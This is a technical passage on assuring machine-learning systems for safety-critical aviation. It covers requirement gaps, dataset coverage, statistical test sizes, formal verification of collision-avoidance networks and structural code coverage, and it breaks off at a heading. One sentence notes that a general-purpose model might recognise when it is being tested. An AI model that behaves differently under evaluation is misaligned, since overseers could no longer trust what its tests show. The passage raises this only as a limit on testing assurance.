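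Goodloe's distinction separates tasks whose Correctness engineers can check from tasks where they mostly can't. It doesn't show whether the requirements are complete, because a precise specification can still leave something out. For example, rules for collision avoidance might define a safe distance between aircraft exactly but omit people on the ground. Reviewers can read a written specification and ask what is absent, but this is harder with a collection of photographs because they would have to notice which photographs were never taken.

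Goodloe hopes that topological data analysis may eventually help. This branch of mathematics finds features of a dataset's overall shape that persist despite noise, and a trained network ought to be consistent with them. Engineers could then test the network against these features as they would against any other specification. The research is at an early stage, and more of it is unlikely to solve the problem of gaps in the data. If a dataset contains no landings in fog, any features calculated from it will also leave out fog.

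### The semantic gap

Simon Burton, a safety researcher based in Germany, has worked on the same problem with several groups of colleagues. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019) described a semantic gap in autonomous systems, where the normal conditions for fully specifying the intended behaviour are absent. They linked it to a responsibility gap, where the normal conditions for holding people morally responsible for harm are also absent.

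*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) defines the semantic gap as the difference between intended and specified functionality that arises when people's implicit, ambiguous intentions are more diverse than the explicit specification. It attributes the gap to three causes: the environment is complex and unpredictable, the system and its interactions with people and other machines are too, and people are handing over decisions to a system that lacks their understanding of the context. The third cause is the most troublesome for perception. A driving instructor can tell a learner to watch out for pedestrians without defining the word, but a camera supplies only pixel values, none of which identifies a pedestrian by itself.

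In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) shows that a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves engineers to decide what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance the system must detect one, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many misses in a row are acceptable. If a car travels at 15 metres per second and its camera takes ten pictures a second, five successive misses use up 7.5 metres of braking distance. Whether that is acceptable depends on the brakes and the road, so engineers cannot settle it by collecting more labelled pictures.

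Nobody can list the right output for every possible input, so Burton expresses the safety requirements as a contract:

$$\forall i \in I.\ A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

For every input $i$ that satisfies the assumptions $A$ about the environment and the rest of the system, the output $M(i)$ must satisfy the guarantees $G$. The guarantees can set limits on error rates, on runs of errors, or on sensitivity to lighting and sensor noise. They can also require the network's confidence scores to be realistic, so that detections with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time.

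Where $A$ is false, the contract requires nothing. If Boeing had written one for MCAS, $A$ might have included a correct angle-of-attack reading and a pilot who reacts within a few seconds. The reading was false on both accident flights, so the system could have met the contract even as the aircraft crashed. A search for missing requirements therefore has to include the assumptions. For each one, the applicant needs either evidence that it will hold or a requirement for what the system does if it does not. Burton says assurance must include an argument that the requirements have no significant gaps, but does not develop one and sets aside whether the assumptions stay valid in operation.

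Part of the reason is that statistics can measure only some kinds of uncertainty. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* borrows a scale of uncertainty from economics. The lower levels cover random variation and limited confidence in a measurement, which people can express as numbers. Higher levels cover doubt about whether the evidence is complete, and the top level covers ignorance of how the situation works, including unknown unknowns. A missing requirement usually belongs to the upper levels, so collecting more data of the same kind won't reveal it.

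The latest work in this line is *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, which Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) wrote for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. They still find gaps between the assurance available for autonomous AI-based systems and that for conventional ones. They propose a framework that combines several extensions to existing methods, and expect it to partly reduce these gaps.

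### What "complete" can mean

A set of requirements can only be complete relative to something, such as a list of hazards, a partition of the ODD, or everything the stakeholders want. An applicant can check the requirements against the first two, but not the third.

The hazard list for a learned system that finds the runway in camera images during landing might include reporting a runway where there is none, reporting the runway in the wrong place, and failing to report one that is in view. For each hazard, the reviewer looks for a requirement that prevents it or limits its effects, or for a recorded reason why none is needed. The reviewer then asks whether the requirement is strict enough for the severity of the hazard and which assumptions it depends on. The check ends when every hazard has an answer. It can't reveal a hazard that is missing from the list or was assigned the wrong severity.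 Boeing included unintended activation of MCAS in its assessment, for example, but rated the severity too low and treated repeated activation as equivalent to a single one.

A partition divides the ODD into cells so that every set of conditions falls into exactly one. The reviewer checks that there are no gaps or overlaps between cells, that each cell has a required behaviour, and that the requirements also cover what happens when the system leaves the ODD. In *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus describe a hypothetical camera system that locates an aircraft approaching a tanker to refuel in flight. They refine a requirement to work in clear and cloudy skies into four lighting conditions: sunny morning, cloudy morning, sunny afternoon and cloudy afternoon. A reviewer would ask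 where night belongs. If night is outside the ODD, the requirements should cover what the system does when darkness falls during refuelling.

No such check exists for everything the stakeholders want. Holloway describes desired behaviour as a collective understanding among the people who have both an interest in the product and the authority to influence its design. A reviewer can't compare that understanding with a document, because some of it is unspoken, some of it is contradictory, and people often discover what they want only when they see a product that does something else. People living under the flight path have an interest but no authority, so their needs are included only if a regulator or safety engineer represents them. Interviews, prototypes and studies of past accidents reveal missing requirements, but they can't show that none remain. Even careful research projects have missing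 requirements, as the FAA-sponsored runway alignment study found.

The Overarching Properties define Intent as completeness relative to what the stakeholders have expressed, which is closest to this last kind. An applicant can claim completeness relative to a hazard list and a partition, explain how the team drew them up, and state the assumption that nothing important lies outside both. This argument is weaker than the definition suggests, but reviewers know which assumption to challenge.

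### How a dataset becomes a requirement

The network learns from the training examples how to handle cases that the written requirements don't cover. Suppose the requirements for the refuelling camera don't cover an aircraft half hidden behind the refuelling boom. The network will learn to report either the visible half or the area the whole aircraft must occupy, depending on which one the people labelling the images draw a box around. Their labelling convention then becomes a requirement, perhaps without anyone on the safety team having seen it.

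An applicant therefore has to review the dataset as part of the defined intended behaviour. That means showing several things about it:

| Property of the data | What the applicant has to show | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every cell of the partition has enough examples | Count the examples in each cell |
| Representativeness | The mix of conditions matches expected use, or the analysis corrects for the difference | Compare the mix with operating records |
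| Label accuracy | The recorded answers are right | Have other people relabel a random sample |
| Absence of bad samples | No example is corrupted, duplicated, out of date, from outside the ODD or altered by an attacker | Screen the files and inspect unusual ones |

De Cacqueray and colleagues show how written requirements can govern the data for their refuelling camera. Each lighting condition must make up 25% of the images in the main datasets. Images with only F-15s, images with only F-16s, and images with both must each make up 30%, and the remaining 10% must contain no receiving aircraft. Each image may belong to only one dataset, so that engineers don't test the network on images it was trained on.

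Giving each condition an equal share of the test set helps coverage but may make the set unrepresentative. Suppose the network's error rate is 9% on cloudy mornings and 1% in each of the other three conditions. Its average error rate on the test set is then 3%. If only 5% of actual refuelling takes place on cloudy mornings, the average in service will be 1.4%, and if 60% does, it will be 5.8%. Engineers need equal shares to learn about rare conditions, and the true proportions to estimate how the system will perform in use. They can use one dataset for both purposes if they report results for each condition separately and then weight them by the true proportions.

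Labels need checking in the same detail. If a second team relabels 300 randomly chosen images and finds no mistakes, the applicant can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. The check fails if both teams follow the same mistaken convention. De Cacqueray and colleagues would label images automatically, sorting them into the four lighting conditions by average brightness, but brightness alone cannot distinguish a morning from an afternoon.

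They also describe how a gap in the ODD carries over into the training and test data. A military customer may keep some details of its missions secret, so the developers define the operating conditions incompletely. They then collect training and test data only for the conditions they know about, so the network does well in testing but may do badly on a real mission. The engineers expect to need simulated images because real images don't cover the whole ODD. Simulated images can fill known gaps, but a simulator produces only the conditions that somebody thought to program.

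### Counting combinations and estimating surprises

Some invented numbers for the runway camera show how quickly a partition grows. Suppose the engineers identify eight operating conditions, such as time of day, cloud, rain or snow, visibility, runway surface, runway lighting, terrain and crosswind, and divide each into four values. The number of combinations is

$$4^8 = 65{,}536$$

A record of 10,000 landings could include at most about 15% of them, even if no two landings were alike.

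Pairwise coverage is a more modest target that requires every value of each condition to occur at least once with every value of each other condition. Eight conditions form 28 pairs, and each pair has $4 \times 4 = 16$ combinations of values, which gives 448 combinations to cover. One landing covers 28 of them, one for each pair, so at least 16 landings are necessary. A standard experimental design covers all 448 in 32 landings. The same design can include a ninth condition without more landings, although the number of full combinations would rise to 262,144.

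Pairwise coverage may miss a fault that appears only when three particular values occur together, such as low sun, a wet runway and no runway lights. There are 3,584 such triples, and 32 landings can include at most half of them. One landing per combination is also far too few to estimate how often the network fails, which requires statistical testing. Pairwise coverage is therefore a good way to find omissions in the data but weak evidence that the network is safe.

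All of this concerns conditions that somebody has listed. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives some information about the rest. Suppose the airline sorts 10,000 recorded landings into condition types, this time coarser than the 65,536 combinations, and adds a new type whenever a landing fits none of the existing ones. If $n_1$ types occurred exactly once in $N$ landings, the estimated probability that the next landing will be of a type not yet seen is

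$$\frac{n_1}{N} = \frac{12}{10{,}000} = 0.12\%$$

If we remove each landing from the record in turn and look for its type among the remaining 9,999, we fail to find it only for the 12 landings whose type occurred once. Future landings should be of types not in the record at about the same rate, 12 in 10,000. An airline with 100,000 landings a year could therefore expect about 120 of types that are not in its original record.

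The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Future landings come from the same mix of conditions as the recorded ones. If the airline recorded only in summer, the estimate applies only to summers.
- The landings are independent. Thirty landings in one snowstorm make snow look familiar, although the airline has met it only once.
- The airline applies the same rule for distinguishing types throughout. With broader types, fewer occur only once and the estimate falls, though the weather hasn't changed.
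- Someone can recognise a new type from the record. A condition that no instrument or observer registers will never count as new.

Twelve is also a small count, so the true figure could easily be a third higher or lower. If no type had occurred exactly once, the formula would give zero, but that would not prove that new types cannot occur.

Even at face value, 0.12% is high for a system whose failure could be catastrophic. If each landing represents about an hour of flight, and the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is applied to these surprises alone, the system would be allowed to fail catastrophically in only about one in 1.2 million landings of an unseen type. No test can sample types that nobody has seen, so the applicant has to protect the aircraft in some other way.

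### Managing without completeness

Burton expects that for many applications a convincing argument will be possible only if developers restrict the scenarios in which the system operates or accept that it will sometimes be unavailable. If, for example, the airline uses the runway camera only in daylight, without rain or snow, and on dry runways, three of the eight conditions have only one value each. The number of combinations then falls from 65,536 to 1,024, and 16 landings are enough for pairwise coverage. However, the aircraft needs a reliable way to tell when it has left the permitted conditions, and something else has to take over. If the pilot takes over, the argument has to include evidence about how quickly pilots react.

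Engineers can also use a monitor to constrain the outputs. Goodloe notes that a monitor can check whether a learned autopilot has kept the aircraft inside a defined boundary, although it can't check whether a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat. The system around the component then has an actionable specification, even though the component itself still lacks one. For the runway camera, a monitor could reject any runway position that differs too much from the one calculated by satellite navigation.

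Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It also gives only one command each time the angle of attack rises too high. These limits apply whatever causes one sensor to give a false reading, so the engineers can work from a short list of unacceptable effects instead of trying to foresee every cause. This kind of constraint still depends on someone having identified those effects, on independent information to compare with the output, and on the aircraft being able to fly safely without the function.

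The remaining option is to record unexpected events in service and use them to extend the hazard list, the partition and the dataset. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* recommends refining the safety argument continuously after deployment. Goodloe suggests a recorder for learned systems, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, but accepts it would do little for assurance before deployment. Acting on the recorded data also takes time, since retraining a network may mean certifying it again.

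Recording unexpected events protects people only if they survive the first one and the report reaches someone who can act on it. On the flight before the Lion Air accident, the same aircraft had the same fault. MCAS activated 12 times before the crew switched off the electric stabiliser trim and flew on to Jakarta. The maintenance log contained no record of the continuous stall warning or the emergency procedure the crew had used, and the next crew took off without that information.

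## Showing that the trained model meets its requirements

To establish Correctness, an applicant has to show that the trained network meets its written requirements in all foreseeable operating conditions. The applicant can test the network on many inputs and count the failures, or try to prove mathematically that no input in a certain range causes one. Testing works for a network of any size but covers only a sample of inputs. A proof covers every input in the range but becomes very hard to find as the network or the range grows.

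### What a run without failures establishes

Suppose a network fails each trial with an unknown probability $p$, and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find out what a clean run rules out, we look for the value of $p$ at which such a run would happen only one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

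After $n$ trials without a failure, the applicant can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The same calculation explains why 300 relabelled images supported a limit of 1% on wrong labels. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Each failure during testing increases the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which presents a way of evaluating learned control policies, states that 45 trials without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. By the same method, the tester would need 77 trials in total if one failed and 105 if two failed.

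A good network can also easily fail a test that allows no failures. If its true failure rate is half the limit $p_0$, it has only about a 22% chance of passing the $3/n$ test. For a 90% chance, its failure rate must be nearly 30 times lower than the limit. A test that tolerates some failures is fairer to the applicant but needs more trials. With the confidence interval in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a network at half the limit needs about $7.7/p_0$ trials for a roughly even chance of passing.

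### One failure in a billion hours

If each hour of flight counts as a trial, the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures requires

$$n \approx \frac{3}{10^{-9}} = 3 \times 10^9 \text{ hours}$$

without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, arrive at the same three billion for runs of a computer program.

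Two papers from the early 1990s made this problem well known. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours before its first failure, so waiting for one would take 114 years with 10,000 copies on test. They also examined a shortcut, in which engineers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. Using data from six programs, they calculated that finding the last fault that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

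Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the question through degrees of belief. An observer who starts with no opinion about a system, and then watches it run for $t_0$ hours without failing, should give it a chance of

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

of surviving another $t$ hours. Even odds of surviving a further billion hours therefore take a billion clean hours. An observer who already trusts the system needs less testing, but the trust needs a basis. If a development method has produced ten products and all ten met their targets, the same kind of reasoning gives the eleventh a chance of 11 in 12, which is far from the certainty required. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several sources of evidence raises confidence, but not by enough to close the gap.

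They did not think the target itself was unreasonable. At a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Simulation could shorten this testing. Ten thousand simulators, each running ten times faster than real time, could log three billion hours in under three and a half years. Butler and Finelli doubted that accelerated testing would help, partly because checking each answer can take longer than producing it. That objection is weaker for collision avoidance, where a program can calculate whether two aircraft came too close. The main difficulty now is validating the simulator. To support a claim about one failure in a billion hours, it must represent very rare events accurately and at the right frequency, and engineers can't confirm that it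 does without a similar amount of real flying.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The method is practical for less severe failures, since the 30,000 trials needed to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability of failure are expensive but possible.

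### Measuring an error rate

Many requirements allow a certain error rate, so the tester has to measure it. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works whatever the true rate is. If $\hat{p}$ is the error rate on $n$ independent examples and $p$ is the true rate, then

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and the margin $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 gives

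$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}445$$

A network that makes errors on 3% of about 18,400 examples therefore has a true error rate between 2% and 4%, with at least 95% confidence. Halving the margin requires four times as many examples. The inequality is therefore suitable for requirements expressed in percentages but impractical for very small rates, since a margin of one in a billion would require about $2 \times 10^{18}$ examples.

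All these formulas assume that the tester draws the examples at random from the conditions of actual use and that the system behaves the same way in a test as in service. The second assumption is reasonable for a runway detector but doubtful for a general-purpose model that can recognise when it is being tested.

### Frames that are not independent

Camera and laser sensors produce many frames a second, so a test can look much larger than it is. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) measured how much this matters for networks that detect cars in laser scans. One of the two public datasets it uses, nuScenes, has 6,019 validation frames from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. Successive frames are half a second apart and show mostly the same cars on the same road.

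If every frame were independent and error-free, the rule of three would support a limit of about 0.05%. With scenes as the independent trials, it supports only 2%. Patel and Jung also had to use some scenes to tune the detector, which left 67 for testing. Even a perfect result on those 67 could not have shown an error rate below about 5% at the confidence they chose. They compared the detectors' performance with various limits 240 times, and reached a definite verdict in 168 of the comparisons when they counted frames but in only 5 when they counted whole recordings.

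Their work also shows that a result from one set of conditions may not hold in another. They set a threshold for discarding uncertain detections so that, in clear weather, no more than 10% of the accepted detections in an average frame would be wrong. The measured share was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. A standard measure of how well the uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections was slightly better in rain, so an engineer checking only that measure would have missed the problem. The rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the only cause. Either way, the applicant needs enough independent recordings in each condition that matters.

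### Operation outside the tested conditions

Even a perfect test applies only to the conditions it sampled. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, include the rest of the system's operation in the calculation. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the failure rate inside the intended conditions, and $q$ the share of operation that takes place outside them. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst and count all of it as failure:

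$$p_{\text{overall}} \le p_{\text{in}}(1-q) + q$$

With a failure rate of 0.0001 inside the conditions and 0.1% of operation outside them, the overall rate could be as high as

$$0.0001 \times 0.999 + 0.001 \approx 0.0011$$

This is eleven times the tested rate, and nearly all of it comes from the untested 0.1%. Even if further testing showed that the network never failed inside its conditions, the worst case would drop only to 0.001. The invented landing record used earlier would lead to a similar figure, because its Good–Turing estimate gave a 0.12% chance that the next landing would be of an unseen type.

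Counting every outside case as a failure is deliberately pessimistic, since a network will usually handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly. But an applicant who wants to use a lower figure has to justify it, and the tests provide no evidence about those inputs. Reducing $q$ or detecting when the system has left its conditions is usually more productive than arguing for a lower figure.

Kläs and colleagues illustrate this with a network that recognises stop signs in Germany. It must not miss a sign without giving a warning in more than 0.2% of cases. The table shows how low a miss rate testing must establish for the whole system to meet this limit. Each row adds one consideration to those above it.

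| What the calculation includes | Allowed miss rate with perfect labels | Allowed miss rate if 0.1% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 0.05% of use is outside the intended conditions | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| A monitor catches 30% of misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| A location check catches about half of the outside use | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The location check works because satellite navigation shows when the car has left Germany, and the engineers can estimate how often that happens. Kläs and colleagues would not give numerical credit to more general detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm on familiar inputs, but they cannot measure how many unfamiliar inputs it catches because they have no representative sample of them. Kläs and colleagues still recommend these detectors as a last line of defence.

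A wrong label can hide a miss, so a test with label errors has to allow fewer misses. In a test with 100,000 images and a required confidence of 99.99%, the network has to miss fewer than 149 signs if the labels are perfect, and fewer than 64 if one label in a thousand is wrong.

### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification can prove that a relation $\varphi(x, f(x))$ between the network's input and output holds for every input $x$ in a region $D$, not only for sampled inputs. Such a claim is called an input-output property. For collision avoidance, $D$ might contain every encounter in which the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and $\varphi$ might require that the network not output "clear of conflict". Local robustness is the special case in which $D$ is a small neighbourhood of one input and $\varphi$ requires the classification to stay the same.

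A solver searches for a counterexample, an input in $D$ for which $\varphi$ is false. If it proves that none exists, the property holds. This is difficult because of the function applied in each unit of the network, commonly $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A tiny network shows how this works. It has one input $x$ between 0 and 1, two inner units and one output $y$:

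$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x - 0.5), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 0.5 - x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The property to prove is that $y$ never exceeds 0.6. A quick method calculates the range of each unit separately. Both lie between 0 and 0.5, so $y$ is at most 1. That is true but too loose to prove the property, because it ignores the fact that the two units can't both be large at once. The solver therefore splits the problem:

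- If $x \ge 0.5$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = x - 0.5$, which is at most 0.5.
- If $x \le 0.5$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $y = 0.5 - x$, which is also at most 0.5.

Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs between 0 and 1. The network is a linear formula within each case, which a computer can check easily. But each unit that can be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases.

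The solver Reluplex and its successor Marabou are designed to avoid most of these cases. They first calculate bounds on each unit's input, which often show that a unit is always zero or always positive in the region. They then search for a counterexample while ignoring the $\max$ functions, repair the units whose values violate those functions, and split a unit into two cases only if repairs keep failing. Goodloe describes another family of methods, called abstract interpretation. These methods resemble the quick calculation above but use more refined shapes than separate ranges. They are faster than the solvers, but they sometimes fail to prove a property that is true.

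### Collision-avoidance networks and the limits of proof

Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced the solver Reluplex in 2017 and tried it on 45 prototype networks designed to replace the large lookup tables in the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. Each network has five inputs, 300 hidden units and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. For 42 of the networks, they proved that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. They also found a case with large vertical separation in which one network gave an unexpected advisory, violating a different property. The solver ran out of time on another property.

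This is strong evidence for the properties they proved, since no amount of testing could cover every input in those ranges. But the proofs don't cover requirements that nobody formalised or encounters outside those ranges. More generally, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993, a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, which may differ from the real thing. For instance, a proof about the network's advice doesn't show that the sensors measured the distance correctly or that the aircraft can turn as sharply as the advice requires.

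The number of weights is only a rough guide to whether a solver can handle a network, because the difficulty also depends on how many units can switch between zero and positive within the region being checked. Even a small network may be too difficult over a wide region. By 2025, the best tools could prove local robustness for some networks with millions of weights, in small regions around individual images. Proving that such a network recognises every runway in its operating conditions is much harder, because nobody has a formula for which images show a runway and the region would contain an enormous variety of images.

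Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) judged in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that formal solvers could not handle realistic aerospace models. Their runway detector uses a standard image network with about 25 million weights, roughly 2,000 times as many as one of the collision-avoidance networks. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reports on a project that ran until September 2024, also concludes that safety assurance needs significant advances.

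Proof can still help when it covers only part of a system's operation. Ray and Thakkar show that if a proof rules out failure for all but a share $w$ of the inputs, testers need to sample only that share, and the number of trials falls from $3/p_0$ to $3w/p_0$. A proof covering 99.9% of operation would reduce three billion trials to three million. This reduction depends on knowing how often each kind of input occurs. If the unproved share is actually 0.2% when the engineers think it is 0.1%, their three million trials support a failure limit twice as high as the one they claim.

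Proofs of local robustness can also support a statistical argument. If a solver proves robustness around each of 300 randomly chosen images, the applicant can be 95% confident that the network is robust around at least 99% of images drawn the same way. Goodloe cites evidence that a classifier may have to give up some accuracy to become robust, so the applicant should check both on the same network.

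### Bounds on generalisation

A network generalises if it performs about as well on new inputs as on the examples it learned from. A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on the difference in performance between the two. Such a bound is attractive to an applicant because it could turn the error rate on the training examples into a guarantee about performance in service, without using up data on a separate test.

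In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to quantify how well their models generalise. EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting the paper's objectives. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project, investigating generalisation guarantees, the representativeness of data, and the robustness of models and training algorithms. EASA published the final report in 2024 and said the partners had identified some methods and tools, assessed them on complex aviation examples, and proposed a general development process.

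How usable a generalisation bound is depends largely on the number of networks that training could have produced. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a network chosen before anyone looks at the data. Training does the opposite and picks, out of a huge number of possible networks, one that does well on the examples. If there are $K$ possible networks, any of them might look good by luck, and the simplest bound allows for this by multiplying the probability of a misleading result by $K$:

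$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2K/0.05)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

One of the collision-avoidance networks has 13,305 weights. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, there are up to $2^{425{,}760}$ possible networks, and a margin of 1 percentage point requires about 1.5 billion training examples. With a million examples, the margin is 38 percentage points. For the runway detector, which has 25 million weights, a million examples would give a margin far above 100 percentage points, too large to be of any use to the applicant.

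Researchers have found tighter bounds, for example by allowing a smaller margin for simple networks than for complicated ones. Such bounds may help engineers compare training methods, but the ordinary test is hard to improve on, because about 18,400 fresh examples give the same margin of 0.01 for a network of any size. Both approaches assume that the data come from the same mix of conditions as actual use, so neither removes the doubt about coverage.

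### Keeping the qualification data apart

The figure of 18,400 is valid only if the test examples had no influence on the network. If some were also in the training set, the network may have memorised the answers. Developers also need a larger sample if they test several networks on the same examples and keep the best. With 20 candidates, $K$ is 20 in the formula above, and the required sample rises from about 18,400 to about 33,400. If the developers look at the failures, change the network and test again, they cannot determine $K$, because each new network depends on earlier results. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, accept that developers may sometimes evaluate several models on the test data, but warn that without careful control this can invalidate the guarantees.

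Developers usually divide the data into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set, compare candidates on a validation set, and use the test or qualification set only for the final evaluation. In Durand and colleagues' process, a separate team also keeps part of the data from every collection campaign and never releases it to the developers. If the network fails, that team may describe the general type of failure but doesn't hand over the images. The developers also divide the data by landing, so that images from the same landing never appear in both the training and qualification sets.

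Durand and colleagues have too few real images to show that their detector meets its requirement of at most one failure in 10,000 approaches. The qualification set has 3,488 images from nine flights. Even if every image counted as an independent approach and the detector made no mistakes, the result would only support a claim of at most about one failure in 1,160. They therefore estimate the failure rate mainly from simulated approaches. Their algorithm concentrates on conditions in which failure seems likely, then weights the results by how often those conditions occur. In a demonstration that they deliberately stopped early, the estimate was 0.0058, which is 58 times the limit. They suggest improving the network or using it only within two nautical miles of the runway. The estimate depends on how realistic the simulated images are, and they would check this against flight tests.

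They also train the detector on every airport where the aircraft is expected to operate, and call this healthy overfitting. This is a sensible way to improve safety on known routes, but a good test result at those airports gives little evidence of how the detector would perform at a new one. The approved conditions should therefore include the list of airports.

### Checking the network on its target hardware

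Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a smaller computer in the aircraft. The conversion may round the weights to fewer digits, remove weights that seem unimportant, or combine calculation steps. Each change is small, but it can reverse a decision when two outputs have nearly equal scores.

Even with identical weights, two computers can produce different results because they round after each addition and may add the numbers in different orders. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, because $10^8 + 1$ is rounded to $10^8$. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Processors that divide a sum among many parallel units may add in an order that the engineers didn't choose.

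Cima and colleagues therefore make it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the model is moved to the operational platform. The development process they describe verifies the trained model and the version that will fly in separate stages. The second stage also covers running time, memory use and similar properties, for which ordinary software methods work well. Durand and colleagues measure final performance on the converted network, so the result includes any effect of the conversion.

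An applicant who has verified only the original network can try to bound the difference between it and the converted network. If both give the same answer on 30,000 randomly chosen inputs, they probably disagree on fewer than 1 in 10,000. That may be enough to carry over a measured error rate, but not a proof, since a single disagreement could be a counterexample. To carry over a proof, the applicant has to show that conversion changes no output score by more than some amount $\eta$ anywhere in the region. If the original proof showed that the right answer's score always leads by more than $2\eta$, the converted network will give the right answer too. Otherwise, the engineers have to run the solver again on the converted network, with the rounding included.

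## Showing that the model contains no harmful hidden functionality

A network can meet every written requirement and still behave in ways the requirements don't cover. To establish Innocuity, the applicant has to show that none of this extra behaviour has an unacceptable impact. In ordinary software, extra behaviour usually comes from extra code, which developers can find and then remove or justify. A neural network has no such code, so the applicant has to search its behaviour, limit the harm it can do, or both.

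### Finding unintended functions in ordinary code

Developers start by tracing each piece of code to the requirement it implements. Code without a requirement should stand out, but people do the tracing and can overlook it. Requirements-based tests may also miss it, because they test only the behavior that the requirements describe. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, included structural coverage analysis partly for this reason.

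In structural coverage analysis, developers run the requirements-based tests and record which parts of the code they exercise. If some part never runs, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the program. Developers are not allowed to cover that part by writing a test from the code itself, because the test would then check the code against itself instead of against the requirements.

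Software at Levels A to C needs statement coverage, which means the tests run every statement at least once. Levels A and B also need decision coverage, in which every decision comes out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition can change its decision's outcome by itself.

Suppose a programmer writes the drone's manoeuvre subsystem by hand. The drone should manoeuvre if another aircraft is near (A) and either the distance is shrinking (B) or the remote pilot has ordered a manoeuvre (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)", and four tests achieve MC/DC:

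| Test | A: aircraft near | B: distance shrinking | C: pilot's order | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. A decision with $n$ conditions generally needs at least $n+1$ tests, whereas trying every combination takes $2^n$. For 36 conditions, the minimum is generally 37 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 69 billion tests, or 22 years at 100 tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues report two decisions of at least this size in the software of five airborne systems.

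Suppose the programmer has left in a fourth condition, D, which makes the drone manoeuvre whenever two sensor readings are equal. The decision becomes "(A and (B or C)) or D". Tests 1 and 2 still achieve statement and decision coverage, although D is never true. An MC/DC analysis would show that no test has demonstrated D's effect. No requirement gives a reason to write such a test, so a reviewer will ask why D exists.

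MC/DC does not catch every mistake. If the programmer had misplaced a bracket and written "(A and B) or C", the drone would obey the pilot's order even with no aircraft nearby, and all four tests would pass because none combines an order with an absent aircraft. The official guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues quote therefore says only that requirements-based testing and structural coverage together give greater confidence that there are no unintended functions.

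### Why one test can cover a whole network

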